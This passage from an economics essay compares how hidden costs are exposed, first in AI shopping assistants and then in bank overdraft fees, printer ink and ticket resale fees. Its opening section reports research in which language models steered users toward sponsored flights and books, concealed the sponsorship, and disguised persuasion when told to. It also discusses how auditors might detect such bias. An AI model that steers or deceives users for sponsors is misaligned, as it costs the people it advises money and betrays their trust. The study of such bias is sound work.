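If users rarely notice bias, competitors, journalists and auditors have to expose it. Their most direct method is a paired comparison, in which they ask the assistant the same question twice, changing only the feature they suspect of causing bias, and check whether the answer changes.

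*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applies this to a simulated travel agency. One language model, which knows the agency's commissions, writes a message about a package holiday, and another plays the traveller. The traveller sees the same holiday once with this message and once with a plain list of facts. A fixed rule turns the traveller's impressions into a decision to accept or decline. With one model as the traveller, the message produced a net 11 more acceptances than the list of facts across 143 pairs, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. With a smaller model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points.

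These figures come from small models reading messages about holidays where the choice was already close, so they don't predict how many real travellers an agency would sway. The bigger obstacle for a rival is getting a neutral message to compare against. Liu could write one himself, and the travel company could run the same test by removing the commission instructions from its own assistant. An outsider can't see those instructions or remove them, so it has to find some other neutral baseline.

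One possible baseline is the same company's model accessed through a programming interface (API) for developers, without the consumer app's standing instructions. Another is a competitor's assistant. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews in September 2026, three times each, and sent the same questions to the APIs of the first two. Their results show how unstable these baselines are, although the study was not designed to detect paid bias.

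When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18 per cent of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The figure was 29 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for AI Overviews. These are slight underestimates, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews.

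The API was a poor stand-in for the app. When given the same question less than a second apart, ChatGPT's app and API shared 12 per cent of the websites they displayed as sources, and Gemini's shared 15 per cent. ChatGPT's API leaned towards manufacturers' sites, while its app leaned towards technology magazines. A rival that used the API as a neutral baseline could easily mistake that difference for commercial bias. Comparing competitors is no safer, since ChatGPT and Gemini had no sources in common in 77 per cent of comparisons.

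An outsider can manage random variation alone by repeating the question. In the example from the first section, payment raised the airline's share of recommendations from 20 to 70 per cent. Comparing about a dozen conversations with a dozen from a suitable baseline would usually reveal a change that large. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,600 of each, which an AI company could easily afford. But if the company tested 200 product categories at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about ten would look biased by chance even if the assistant had no bias.

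Personalisation makes bias harder to detect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used fresh, logged-out sessions to keep user history from affecting the answers. An assistant that steered only users who seemed wealthy, or who had never questioned its advice, would show no bias in such a test. The models in Wu and colleagues' study already treated rich and poor users differently without being instructed to. An auditor could invent customers with different histories, but would have to repeat the questions for each one. Collecting conversations from real users would capture the personalisation, but hardly any two people would have asked the same thing in the same circumstances, so the answers would be hard to compare.

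Small technical choices can also overturn a result. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment from the published description, models appeared to conceal the sponsorship in only 3 per cent of cases. The model used to classify the replies had also been reading the other models' private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsor" there as disclosure. After the researchers removed the reasoning from the classifier's input, concealment averaged 72 per cent across the ten open models. Another fault had cut the measured rate of sponsored recommendations to under 5 per cent. A journalist's first attempt at such a test might well contain errors like these, and a company accused of bias would look for them.

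The model being tested can also change. Maier and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 per cent of the time in the original study, compared with 45 per cent in theirs. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model but kept its name. A rival that took two months to gather evidence could find that the assistant it had tested had been replaced.

Automatic detectors need no baseline because they look for signs of persuasion in a single answer. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could recognise manipulative framing in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. That may be enough to choose conversations for closer review, but a flag is weak evidence against a company. If one answer in 100 is paid, a detector that flags 80 per cent of paid answers and 10 per cent of unpaid ones would flag 80 paid and 990 unpaid answers out of 10,000.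 More than nine in ten of the flagged answers would be unpaid.

Enthusiasm is also a poor sign of sponsorship. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79 per cent of the product recommendations that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected, and called something "the best" in 73 per cent. Gemini expressed a preference in 7 per cent. Nobody has shown that money explains the difference, which may just be a matter of style. Models that hide their persuasion most need to be detected, but they would also be the hardest to detect. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide the persuasion, the difference in length between descriptions of sponsored and other books fell from 67 words to 29, and the chatbots largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions.

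### Why a tilt does not prove payment

A rival that had measured a bias beyond doubt would still have to show that sponsorship caused it. In their experiments, Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, and Wu and colleagues did the same with airlines, so any preference for the sponsors had to come from the sponsorship. But companies that can afford to pay for recommendations tend to be large and well known, and a model trained on ordinary web pages would probably recommend many of them even without sponsorship.

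Zac and Gal's experiment shows how strong such innocent causes can be. People who used the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than people who searched for products themselves, although the researchers had not told those assistants to steer them. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. If a rival found that an assistant's users were paying extra for established brands, that would be a real cost to them but not necessarily evidence of commercial bias.

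Deals between AI companies and content providers could also affect which products an assistant recommends, even if no seller has paid. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Google license content from Reddit and that OpenAI has a deal with the publisher Axel Springer. These contracts could affect recommendations if they make certain reviews easier for an assistant to find.

Patterns in an assistant's recommendations can help narrow down the reasons for them. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise users to be warier when an assistant suggests a new or little-known product, because training data is less likely to explain the suggestion. A rival could extend this idea by tracking recommendations before and after a company starts advertising with the assistant's maker. If the assistant begins to recommend that company's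 products more often, but not similar products from non-advertisers, fame is no longer a good explanation. But companies often advertise when they launch a new product, and the assistant may recommend it more because it is better or attracts more reviews.

Camargo's proof that outputs alone cannot reveal deliberate adjustment applies to all of these methods. Showing intent would require the assistant's instructions, its training records or the contract with the sponsor, which a competitor normally cannot access.

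However, a competitor may not need to show intent. The traveller to Lisbon loses $130 whether the airline paid for the recommendation or the model preferred a famous name. A rival could run a few thousand flight searches, publish how much more the other assistant's choices cost, and leave readers to guess why. Those figures would be much easier to defend than an accusation of bribery, but this approach works only where people can use price or another simple measure to tell which answer was better.

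## Bank fees: what happened when hidden charges were revealed

An overdraft fee is far easier to prove than a biased recommendation. A bank charges it for covering a payment that takes an account below zero. The amount appears on the customer's statement, and anyone can look up what each bank charges. US banks still earned more than $11 billion from overdraft and related fees every year from 2015 to 2019, although competition and bad publicity ought to work well against hidden charges in a market like this.

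### How a free account makes money

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes in *Overdraft Lending* (2024) how covering overdrafts went from an occasional favour to a source of income for banks. Bank staff once decided case by case whether to cover a cheque that would otherwise bounce, and a 1976 survey of banks around New York and Washington found a median fee of $5. Banks later automated these decisions and began to cover debit card purchases too, although a declined purchase usually costs the customer nothing. By 2000 the average fee had passed $20, and by 2024 more than half of institutions with over $10 billion in assets charged $35. Meanwhile, banks became less likely to charge monthly fees, which customers could compare more easily.

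In Gabaix and Laibson's terms, the account is the base good and the overdraft is the add-on. At several banks that gave the CFPB data for 2023, the average overdraft fee was $32.50, while the main cost behind it, unpaid balances, was about $5 for each overdraft that incurred a fee. At eight very large institutions in 2022, overdraft fees brought in $3.77 per account per month, or about $45 a year, all of it from customers who overdrew.

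Gabaix and Laibson also list minimum-balance fees among the charges that banks leave out of their marketing. A bank typically waives its monthly fee for customers who keep enough money in the account, so people without savings pay for an account that people with savings get for free.

Overdraft fees fall on much the same group. According to the CFPB, 9 per cent of customers pay 79 per cent of overdraft and bounced-payment fees. Each pays more than ten a year, at a median cost of $380. *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap* (Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, 2026) cites a survey in which 34 per cent of people with household incomes below $65,000 lived in households that had paid such a fee in the past year, compared with about 10 per cent of those with incomes above $175,000.

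Some of these people are not naive in the theory's sense, because they overdraw knowingly when they need the money. Others could easily have avoided the fee. In *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, Stango and Zinman (2011) found that among people with both a bank account and a credit card, more than half of overdraft fees were avoidable, because the customer had enough money or credit elsewhere. Paying by credit card would often have replaced a $35 fee with a few pennies of interest. If an informed customer values the attention this takes at $5, a seventh of the fee, hiding the fee would be profitable once more than one customer in seven was naive.

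Frequent overdrafters tend to have less credit to fall back on, so avoiding the fee may cost them more than paying it. They would gain most from moving to a bank without overdraft fees, and such a bank could hope to attract them by warning them about the fees.

### What customers know about their fees

A survey in Don Cruickshank's 2000 report on UK banking asked people how accurately they knew the charges on their own account, and about half chose "Not at all". Gabaix and Laibson use this result to motivate their model, but it doesn't show that people underestimate the charges. Someone who doesn't know the overdraft fee may still suspect it is high and take care to avoid it.

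Later US surveys come closer to measuring that mistake. In a CFPB survey of people whose households had paid an overdraft fee, 43 per cent said the latest fee had surprised them, 35 per cent had thought it possible and 22 per cent had expected it. In a survey that Stango and Zinman used, 60 per cent of overdrafters said they had thought there was enough money in the account. They may have known about the fee but misjudged their balance. Neither survey shows the share of all customers who are naive, because both leave out people who avoided the fee.

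The economist Sumit Agarwal and co-authors found that credit card holders got better at avoiding late fees and similar charges after paying them, but that the lesson faded. Stango and Zinman point out that people who pay a fee may learn something new about it or may simply start to notice it. In their own data, 54 per cent of people who paid an overdraft fee in one month paid another the next month, as did 81 per cent of those who paid five or more. Learning evidently does little to help customers who are short of money every month.

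### A bank that advertised half-price overdrafts

Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, charged 60 per cent annual interest on overdrafts in 2012, substantially more than credit cards typically charged. Customers had to click through several screens or contact the bank to find the rate. The first screen after they logged in showed their own money and their unused overdraft credit as a single sum.

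In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with the bank, which texted 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but had not used it in the previous three months. From September to December, the bank sent some randomly chosen customers a reminder that the overdraft was available, without mentioning its price. It offered others half their overdraft interest back, either alone or together with a discount on debit card use or automatic bill payments. It texted a third group only about debit cards or bill payments.

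About 31 per cent of the customers overdrew during the campaign. The messages changed that share as follows:

| Message | Compared with | Change in share who overdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft available, no price | Messages that did not mention overdrafts | +0.9 points |
| Half-price overdraft, all versions | Overdraft available, no price | −1.2 points |
| Half-price overdraft alone | Overdraft available, no price | −0.7 points |
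| Half-price overdraft and bill-payment discount | Overdraft available, no price | −1.4 points |
| Half-price overdraft and debit card discount | Overdraft available, no price | −1.7 points |

Advertising a discount therefore led to less borrowing than advertising the same overdraft without a price. Alan and colleagues conclude that customers had been underestimating the cost, and that even a generous offer reminded them of it. The combined offers had the largest effect, perhaps because they mentioned overdrafts alongside the payments that cause them. The fall in borrowing for the discount alone could be due to chance.

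The experiment had no randomly chosen group that received no messages, so the baseline here is customers whose messages never mentioned overdrafts. The first two rows together imply that customers who received the discount overdrew about 0.3 points less often than this group, a negligible difference. Halving the price therefore failed to attract people to overdrafts, though it did not clearly put them off either.

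A bank therefore has reason enough not to mention the price of its overdrafts. Suppose 31 of every 100 customers would overdraw at full price and 30 would at half price, borrowing similar amounts. Halving the price would then cut the bank's interest income by slightly more than half. If the bank instead reminds customers that the overdraft exists without mentioning the price, more of them borrow at the full rate.

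Customers might instead have distrusted an offer that looked too good to be true. Alan and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the bank's other discounts did not backfire. A discount on automatic bill payments led more people to sign up for them.

The experiment probably understates the effect a blunt warning could have. Yapi Kredi considered it too unusual to mention the 60 per cent rate, so even the discount messages referred only to "half of the interest charges". But a warning would have to be repeated, because a single message had no measurable effect, and the effect of repeated messages disappeared about two months after the campaign ended. A rival that warned people about overdraft costs would have to keep paying for the campaign, and the bank could respond by reminding customers that the overdraft was available. Alan and colleagues expect the established banks to win such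 a contest.

The experiment tested only half of the curse of debiasing. It showed that the bank earns less from customers who think about the cost, but not whether those customers would stay with the bank, since the messages came from their own bank and concerned one of its products. Turkish banks may have had another reason to stay silent. In 2013 the country's competition authority fined 12 of them for fixing the prices of loans, including overdrafts.

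### When someone merely asks about the fee

People may not need to be told a price at all. Stango and Zinman studied 7,448 Americans who let a market research firm see their bank transactions between 2006 and 2008. The firm occasionally invited them to take online surveys about household finance. Some surveys included a question or two about overdrafts, such as whether the person had overdraft protection, but gave no information about what that person's bank charged.

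In the month someone took such a survey, their chance of paying an overdraft fee fell by 3.7 percentage points from a base of about 30 per cent. Each survey also lowered the chance by 1.7 points over the following two years. Questions about other bank fees or controlling spending had similar effects, while questions about car loans and gift cards had none. People avoided the fees by using their debit cards less and cancelling automatic payments. The effects were strong among people with less education and less confidence in managing money, and not statistically significant among the others.

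People chose whether to take a survey rather than being assigned one at random, but the invitation didn't reveal the subject, so people worried about overdrafts could not pick out the relevant surveys. The study also found no significant effect on the total amount people paid in fees, which suggests that the questions did little for those who paid the most.

The effect lasted far longer than in Turkey, and nobody has established why. Stango and Zinman think the surveys made people watch their balances. If so, an independent party such as a regulator or consumer group can change behaviour cheaply. This doesn't help a rival bank much, because people who watch their balances can avoid fees without switching banks.

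### Why US banks cut their fees

From late 2021, some of the largest US banks did what competing firms may never do, according to the theory. The figures below, from the CFPB's *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels*, cover banks with more than $1 billion in assets. They combine overdraft fees with nonsufficient funds (NSF) fees, which banks charge for refusing a payment.

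| Bank or group | 2019 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $2,061 million | $1,104 million | −46% |
| Wells Fargo | $1,696 million | $937 million | −45% |
| Bank of America | $1,563 million | $140 million | −91% |
| Capital One | $154 million | $1 million | Almost −100% |
| Citibank | $109 million | $2 million | −98% |
| The 550 banks that collected least in 2021 | $1,046 million | $973 million | −7% |
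| All 617 reporting banks | $11,963 million | $5,831 million | −51% |

Revenue had already fallen to $8.8 billion in 2020, but the CFPB says this was mainly because pandemic stimulus payments raised people's balances. It attributes the lasting reduction to new bank policies. Capital One and Citibank dropped both fees. Bank of America cut its overdraft fee from $35 to $10. JPMorgan Chase kept its fee but stopped charging it on overdrafts of up to $50.

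Rivals had been exposing the fees. Chime, an online banking company, launched a free overdraft service in 2018. In American Banker's *Neobanks say they're unfazed by old guard's overdraft moves*, the analyst Alex Johnson said that such companies had convinced many people that banks were "ripping consumers off", even where the products were not radically different. The consulting firm Curinos also credited competition in *Competition Drives Overdraft Disruption* (2021). According to BankBeat, Curinos found that challengers with customer-friendly overdraft policies had improved their recruitment of new customers by 40 per cent since 2017, while institutions without them had suffered a 30 per cent loss. Curinos produced the study with CBA, a bank trade group that had an interest in showing that the market was already solving the problem.

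The timing of the banks' changes fits regulation better than competition. Overdraft revenue reached its highest reported level in 2019, a year after Chime launched its service. Banks changed their policies only when the CFPB made overdrafts a priority for supervision and enforcement. JPMorgan Chase announced its changes in December 2021, and Fox and Portes (2022) report that Wells Fargo and Bank of America followed on 11 January 2022. By June the CFPB was examining overdraft practices at more than 20 banks, according to S&P Global's *Banks change overdraft policies amid competition, regulatory pressure* (2022).

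The pattern across banks also suggests that pressure from regulators led to the cuts. The CFPB supervises institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. The eight banks that collected the most in fees cut their fee revenue by 58 per cent, while revenue barely changed at the 550 that collected the least, mostly small banks outside the CFPB's supervision. If competition from online banks had driven the cuts, small banks would probably have made them too, because an online bank can advertise to their customers as easily as to a large bank's. But small banks' customers may be less willing to move online, so this evidence is only suggestive.

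An earlier rule seems to have had a large effect too. Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. The CFPB cites estimates that overdraft revenue across the market fell from $25 billion in 2009 to $12 billion in 2011. The rule went beyond disclosure, because customers who ignored the bank's request for consent stopped paying overdraft fees on these transactions.

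Brookings' *Getting over overdraft* concluded that it was hard to say whether banks had cut fees because they feared new rules, bad publicity or competition, and noted that the new companies were tiny compared with the banking system. These causes probably reinforced one another. A bank facing an investigation has more reason to drop a fee if a rival is already advertising against it. But there is little evidence that rivals alone would have brought about the same cuts.

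The cuts also provide a rough test of whether banks had been passing the fee income on to customers. If competition had made them return all of it through cheaper accounts, they should have raised other charges when they lost it. But revenue from monthly and cash-machine fees hardly changed, rising from $5.99 billion in 2019 to $6.04 billion in 2023. Banks may therefore have been keeping much of the overdraft income as profit, as happens in Heidhues and colleagues' model when the visible price cannot fall below zero. They may also have made up some of the lost income by paying less interest on deposits, which these figures don't include.

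### The cap that never took effect

In December 2024 the CFPB adopted an overdraft rule for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, to take effect in October 2025. These institutions could charge $5 for an overdraft, or a higher fee that only covered their costs. A bank that wanted to profit from an overdraft would have to treat it as a loan and tell customers its annual interest rate. The CFPB expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year.

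Congress overturned the rule in 2025, before it took effect. Under new leadership, the CFPB also withdrew guidance against surprise fees. In July it released Navy Federal Credit Union from an obligation to repay up to $80.7 million, according to *Surveying The Changing Overdraft Fee Landscape* (Kurzendoerfer, 2025).

So far, fees have not returned to their old level, as might have been expected if regulators' pressure had been the only thing holding them down. But they haven't kept falling either, as they should have if competition had been strong enough. Kurzendoerfer found that reporting banks collected $6.1 billion in 2024, 3 per cent more than the year before. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams found a further rise of 2.3 per cent at the largest banks in 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, where they work, estimates that the whole industry collected $12.4 billion that year. That figure includes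 small banks and credit unions missing from the official series, so it doesn't mean that fees have doubled.

By mid-2026, Ally, American Express, Capital One and Citibank charged no overdraft fees, and none of the 20 largest consumer banks charged for refusing a payment. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo still collected about $1 billion each in overdraft fees in 2025. Some banks have begun to reverse their cuts. *Overdraft Fees Cost Consumers $12.4B as Banks Raise Charges* reports that BMO, which had lowered its fee from $36 to $15, raised it to $20 in 2026. States have started to act, and California has capped credit unions' overdraft fees at $14 since January 2026.

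Open banks and banks that rely on overdraft fees have competed for more than four years, and neither group has driven out the other. Capital One says that dropping its fees attracted new customers and helped it keep existing ones, though it has an interest in saying so. The CFPB observed that few customers change banks, and that deposits did not shift noticeably from small institutions to very large ones after the very large ones cut their fees. A bank that charges nothing for overdrafts may still struggle to attract customers who choose an account for its branches or interest rate.

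The UK went further than the US and banned fixed overdraft fees from April 2020. According to the CFPB, a later evaluation by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the reform caused limited disruption to accounts and credit, and that banks did not fully recover the lost revenue elsewhere. In both countries, hidden fees fell substantially without an equal rise in the visible price, which a price floor could explain.

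### From bank statements to AI answers

The Turkish experiment suggests that the maker of a biased AI assistant could freely promote its shopping advice but would have little reason to announce that it had halved its sponsors' influence, since that would reveal that sponsors had influence. The effect of warnings would probably fade for AI users too. Bank customers are reminded each time they pay a fee, but someone who has heard that an assistant favours sponsors must remember it unprompted weeks later, when she asks about a flight.

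Reminders also help bank customers more than they would help many users of AI advice, who have no precaution as simple as checking a balance or using another card.

Much of the pressure on US banks came from people who knew exactly how much they had lost to fees. When the CFPB asked the public in 2022 about fees that weren't subject to competition, it received more than 80,000 responses, and overdrafts were the most common subject. Large banks also have to report their overdraft income, so officials and journalists could name the banks that earned the most from it. Outsiders have no comparable figures for what companies earn when their AI assistants steer users.

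A rival's promise of unbiased advice is also harder to check than a bank's promise not to charge overdraft fees. The bank's customer can find out whether it charges a fee the first time she overdraws, but the traveller to Lisbon's card statement will never show whether the advice she received was biased.

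## Printer ink and ticket fees: sellers who showed the full cost

US banks cut their overdraft fees under regulatory scrutiny, but well-known companies in printing and ticket resale showed customers the full cost long before any regulator required it. Kodak began selling printers with cheap ink in 2007 and advertised against its rivals' ink prices, but announced its exit from the printer market after five years. StubHub, the largest US ticket resale site, began including its fees in every displayed price in 2014 and went back to hiding them after twenty months.

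### Cheap printers and expensive ink

A New York bank employee told a reporter that he had paid $80 for a Canon printer and then $52 for ink (Associated Press, *Going to the brink over ink*, 2002). Gabaix and Laibson cite the economist Robert Hall's finding that only 3 per cent of printer owners knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Some of the others may have suspected that ink was expensive, but they had no figure to compare between printers.

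*Can OEM's Profit from a $100 Ink Jet Printer?*, by the industry analysts at Lyra Research, estimated how much a printer maker depended on ink. The maker lost about $30 on each typical $100 printer. If the owner printed about 100 pages a month and bought the maker's own ink, the maker recovered that loss by the 199th day and was $160 ahead after three years, which means the ink earned it about $190. If the owner bought another company's ink, the maker never recovered the $30.

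The printer is the base good and the ink is the add-on. An informed buyer can take the precaution of buying ink from another company, just as a hotel guest can use their own mobile phone.

### Kodak's cheaper ink

Kodak, whose grip on copier repairs had prompted Shapiro's argument about honest rivals, tried to become such a rival in printers, where it was a latecomer with hardly any ink profits to protect. It priced black cartridges at $9.99 and colour ones at $14.99, when brand-name cartridges usually cost around $30, according to *Is Kodak Starting an Inkjet War?*. The leading makers had been earning profits of up to 70 per cent on ink. Kodak's printers cost between $149.99 and $299.99, and Fortt (2007) noted in *Kodak inkjets target the heart of HP's profit* that comparable models from Hewlett-Packard (HP), the market leader, cost less. Analysts expected a price war.

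In March 2009 Kodak went further with "Print and Prosper", a campaign to teach the public about ink. It claimed that Americans had overspent by $5 billion on ink in 2008, and that people who printed a lot would save an average of $110 a year by switching to Kodak. A website let them work out their own figure. According to the press release, reproduced in Adorama's *Kodak: Don't Overspend on Inkjet Printing* (2009), more than a million Kodak printers were in use after two years. Kodak had calculated the $5 billion by comparing other brands' ink with its own, but The Recycler's *US survey warns re overpriced ink* (2007) reported a similar estimate from an outside group, the American Consumer Institute, which put the annual cost to consumers at $6 billion.

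HP challenged the $110 claim before the advertising industry's self-regulator. Kodak declined to take part, so the case went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In December Kodak announced that the FTC had closed its inquiry and that Kodak could keep the claim if its advertisements stated more prominently that it assumed four pages a day. Independent reviewers put the saving on ink at 30 to 40 per cent, rather than Kodak's figure of 50 per cent, according to Adorama's *Do Kodak's inkjet printers really save you money?* (2009). Kodak's warning was broadly right, but the company spent part of the campaign's first year defending it, even though it could support it with page counts and cartridge prices.

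### Did buyers respond?

The most favourable account comes from the IPA, the professional body for British advertising, which publishes case studies to show that advertising works. Its *Kodak Inkjet Printer Range* describes people who felt "ripped-off" by ink prices and a campaign that gave them an alternative. Within a year, Kodak's sales quadrupled, its market share rose by ten percentage points, and the campaign returned £1.43 for every £1 spent. These results appear to be from the UK, since the return is given in pounds. The IPA may have chosen the case because it was flattering, but a gain of ten points in a year is hard to explain unless many buyers responded to the message.

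In the US, progress was much slower. *Kodak Tries to Bring Its Digital Revival into Focus* (Burritt, 2011) gives figures from the market research firm IDC. Kodak ranked fifth in the consumer printer market in the first quarter of 2011, with a 5 per cent share, up from 3.5 per cent a year earlier. Even after a price cut, its printers cost 14 per cent more than HP's on average.

That premium was small next to the promised saving. If an HP printer cost $100 and Kodak's cost $114, someone who saved $110 a year on ink would recover the difference in less than two months, and someone who printed a quarter as much would recover it in about six. Buyers who believed Kodak's figures had a strong reason to switch, so Kodak's small share suggests that most buyers either still judged printers mainly by their purchase price or didn't trust the claim.

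Other explanations are possible. Kodak, unlike HP, was new to home printers. In 2007 about 40 per cent of inkjet printers came bundled with a computer or other device, and Kodak chose not to compete for those sales. Kodak's campaign may also have suffered from the curse of debiasing, because a buyer who learned how much HP charged for ink could still buy HP's subsidised printer and fill it with another company's ink. Third-party ink already had 30 to 40 per cent of the market when Kodak arrived. Nobody seems to have measured how many people chose refills because of the campaign.

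### Why Kodak stopped

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and that autumn it announced it would stop selling consumer inkjet printers but keep selling ink to existing owners. Until shortly before, it had suggested that the business was growing strongly, according to Imaging Resource's *Hero no more* (2012).

Kodak's bankruptcy had much larger causes than cheap ink. Digital cameras had destroyed its film business, and by September 2011 the company was heading for its sixth annual loss in seven years. It hoped to pay for its recovery by selling patents, but the bids were little more than a fifth of what it had expected. A healthy company might have kept a growing printer business for several more years.

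Demand for printing was falling too. *HP's printer problem* (Kelleher, 2012) reported that HP's consumer printer revenue had dropped 15 per cent in a year, as people looked at photos on phones and tablets instead of printing them. HP's operating margin on printing fell from 18 to 15 per cent in the two years to fiscal 2011. Competition from Kodak may have contributed, but Kodak's share was only about 5 per cent, so it can hardly have been the main cause.

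The exit is therefore weak evidence that open pricing fails. Kodak's lack of profit is a bigger problem for the optimistic argument. In 2011, after four years of cheap ink, the inkjet business had still not made an operating profit, though Kodak's chief executive was promising one for the following year. A company that earns less on ink has to sell many printers or charge enough for each one, and Kodak had not yet done either.

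### Printers with refillable tanks

A similar pricing model later did much better. In October 2010 Epson, one of the makers that had profited from cartridges, launched a printer in Indonesia with a large ink tank that owners refill from bottles. Such printers cost more to buy and much less to run. By November 2024 Epson had sold more than 100 million of them in about 170 countries (Epson, 2024). Tank printers from all makers then made up about 45 per cent of home and office inkjet shipments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Epson High-Capacity Ink Tank Inkjet Printers Surpass 100 Million Units*.

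No regulator required this, so it may be the best example in either market of competition producing an open price. But Epson probably didn't start doing it to expose hidden costs. It says it designed the printers for emerging economies, and an earlier release, *High-capacity EcoTank printer achieves cumulative global sales of 15 million units*, highlighted strong sales in those countries. Unbranded ink was popular in some of them, and in China it had 90 per cent of the market in 2007. Where most owners avoid the maker's ink, the maker loses money on a cheap printer and does better by charging full price for it. Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts this when few customers are naive. Epson's motives may have been more complicated, and the sales figures don't show what they were.

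Tank printers have not driven out cartridge printers either. Makers can sell tank printers to people who think about running costs and cheap cartridge printers to everyone else, much as in Heidhues and colleagues' model. According to Consumer Reports' *Why Is Printer Ink So Expensive?*, the cost of ink or toner is still printer owners' most common complaint.

### StubHub shows its fees

StubHub lets people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. Sellers set a list price and StubHub adds a buyer's fee, which was about 15 per cent in 2015. Until January 2014, buyers saw the fee only at checkout. The site then began showing the full price from the start and telling visitors that this price included everything.

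Kodak could offer heavy users a lower total bill because it charged for printing differently. StubHub changed only how it displayed its prices. Suppose StubHub and a rival each sell a $100 seat and add a $15 fee. StubHub shows $115 and the rival shows $100, so a buyer who compares those two numbers goes to the rival and pays the same $115. An informed buyer who chooses StubHub saves only the trouble of working out the fee. Gabaix and Laibson's footnote on unavoidable charges describes this situation.

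*"That's the Ticket" Workshop* (2020), an FTC staff paper, cites an economist's account of a ticket resale site that was the only one showing full prices, lost significant market share and gave up the practice. The FTC later identified the site as StubHub. According to the agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), StubHub abandoned full prices by August 2015 because its competitors weren't showing theirs.

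### What hiding the fee was worth

Before it changed back, StubHub ran an experiment that Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. For ten days in August 2015, the site randomly assigned half of its US visitors, several million people in all, to see fees only at checkout, while the other half continued to see full prices. Both groups saw the same tickets from the same sellers and paid the same for any given seat.

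| Hidden fees, compared with full prices | Difference |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Amount spent per buyer | +5.4% |
| Average price per seat | +5.7% |

Hiding the fee brought in more buyers and led people to choose better seats, especially in the first four rows. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to this upgrading. The true share is probably higher, because the additional buyers tended to choose cheaper seats, which lowered the average price. People who would have bought a ticket either way spent 5 to 20 per cent more.

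The upgrade follows from how people search. A buyer with $100 to spend picks a $100 seat and learns at checkout that it costs $115. She could go back and look for an $87 seat, which would come to about $100 with the fee, but fewer than a quarter of the people in the hidden-fee group went back. Many others left without buying. Of those who reached checkout, 18.5 per cent completed the purchase, compared with 33.4 per cent of those who had seen full prices all along. But hiding the fee brought so many more people to checkout that StubHub still earned more.

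Experience protected buyers only a little. Hiding the fee raised revenue by 15 per cent among people who had visited at least ten times, compared with about 22 per cent among newer visitors. On 1 September StubHub hid fees from everyone, so Blake and colleagues could check whether buyers who had already encountered the hidden fee were now more careful than those who hadn't. The two groups spent the same over the next three months. People who bought during the experiment were also slightly more likely to come back if StubHub had hidden the fee from them, whereas customers who felt cheated would be less likely to return.

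An earlier test, run in 2012 when StubHub normally hid its fees, gave similar results. The site showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets to those matches, though that difference could be due to chance. They also chose cheaper seats from those on offer.

Unlike the user of a biased AI assistant, these buyers saw the whole price before they paid. They could have returned to the other tickets with one click, but StubHub still earned a fifth more by showing them the fee late.

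### Why the ticket sellers wanted a law

By the time of the FTC's 2019 workshop, the sellers themselves were asking for regulation. Pollstar, a trade magazine for live entertainment, reported that StubHub, SeatGeek, Ticketmaster and Eventbrite would all support a law requiring sellers to show full prices. Participants and FTC staff described the market as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by hiding its fees whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone showed them.

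The first half of that description fits StubHub's experience well, but the second half is doubtful. The experiment suggests that hidden fees also lead some people to buy a ticket, or a more expensive one, when they otherwise wouldn't have, so sellers as a group may earn more when all of them hide fees. They might still favour a law because they disliked the practice, wanted one national rule or expected one anyway. They also had little to lose by supporting it publicly. But none of them was willing to go first again by showing full prices.

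A law requiring full prices also has to be enforced against all sellers. One workshop participant said that three Canadian provinces had such laws, but that many sellers ignored them because nobody enforced them.

### The US rule of 2025

The FTC adopted its Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in December 2024, and it took effect on 12 May 2025. The rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, and it requires businesses that display any price for these to clearly show the total, including all mandatory fees. The first draft covered many industries, including restaurants, food delivery and car rental, according to Foley & Lardner's *Is Your Company Prepared for the FTC's Junk Fees Rule* (2025). In 2026 the agency began considering rental housing as well, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Housing Rental Markets* (2026).

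StubHub had publicly supported the rule, but the FTC alleged that it planned to comply late because the National Football League was about to publish its schedule, one of the busiest times of StubHub's year. On 14 May the site was still advertising one football ticket at $236 and adding $59 in fees at checkout. The agency sent a warning letter that day, and StubHub had fixed its displays by the next, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $10 million to people who bought tickets during the three-day delay, the FTC announced.

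Those few days reversed the situation of 2014, because StubHub's rivals were now showing full prices and StubHub wasn't. The complaint quotes an internal document from June 2025 that attributed an initial rise in StubHub's business to this difference. The document predicted that StubHub would lose sales once it complied too, because "Lowest lead-in price wins."

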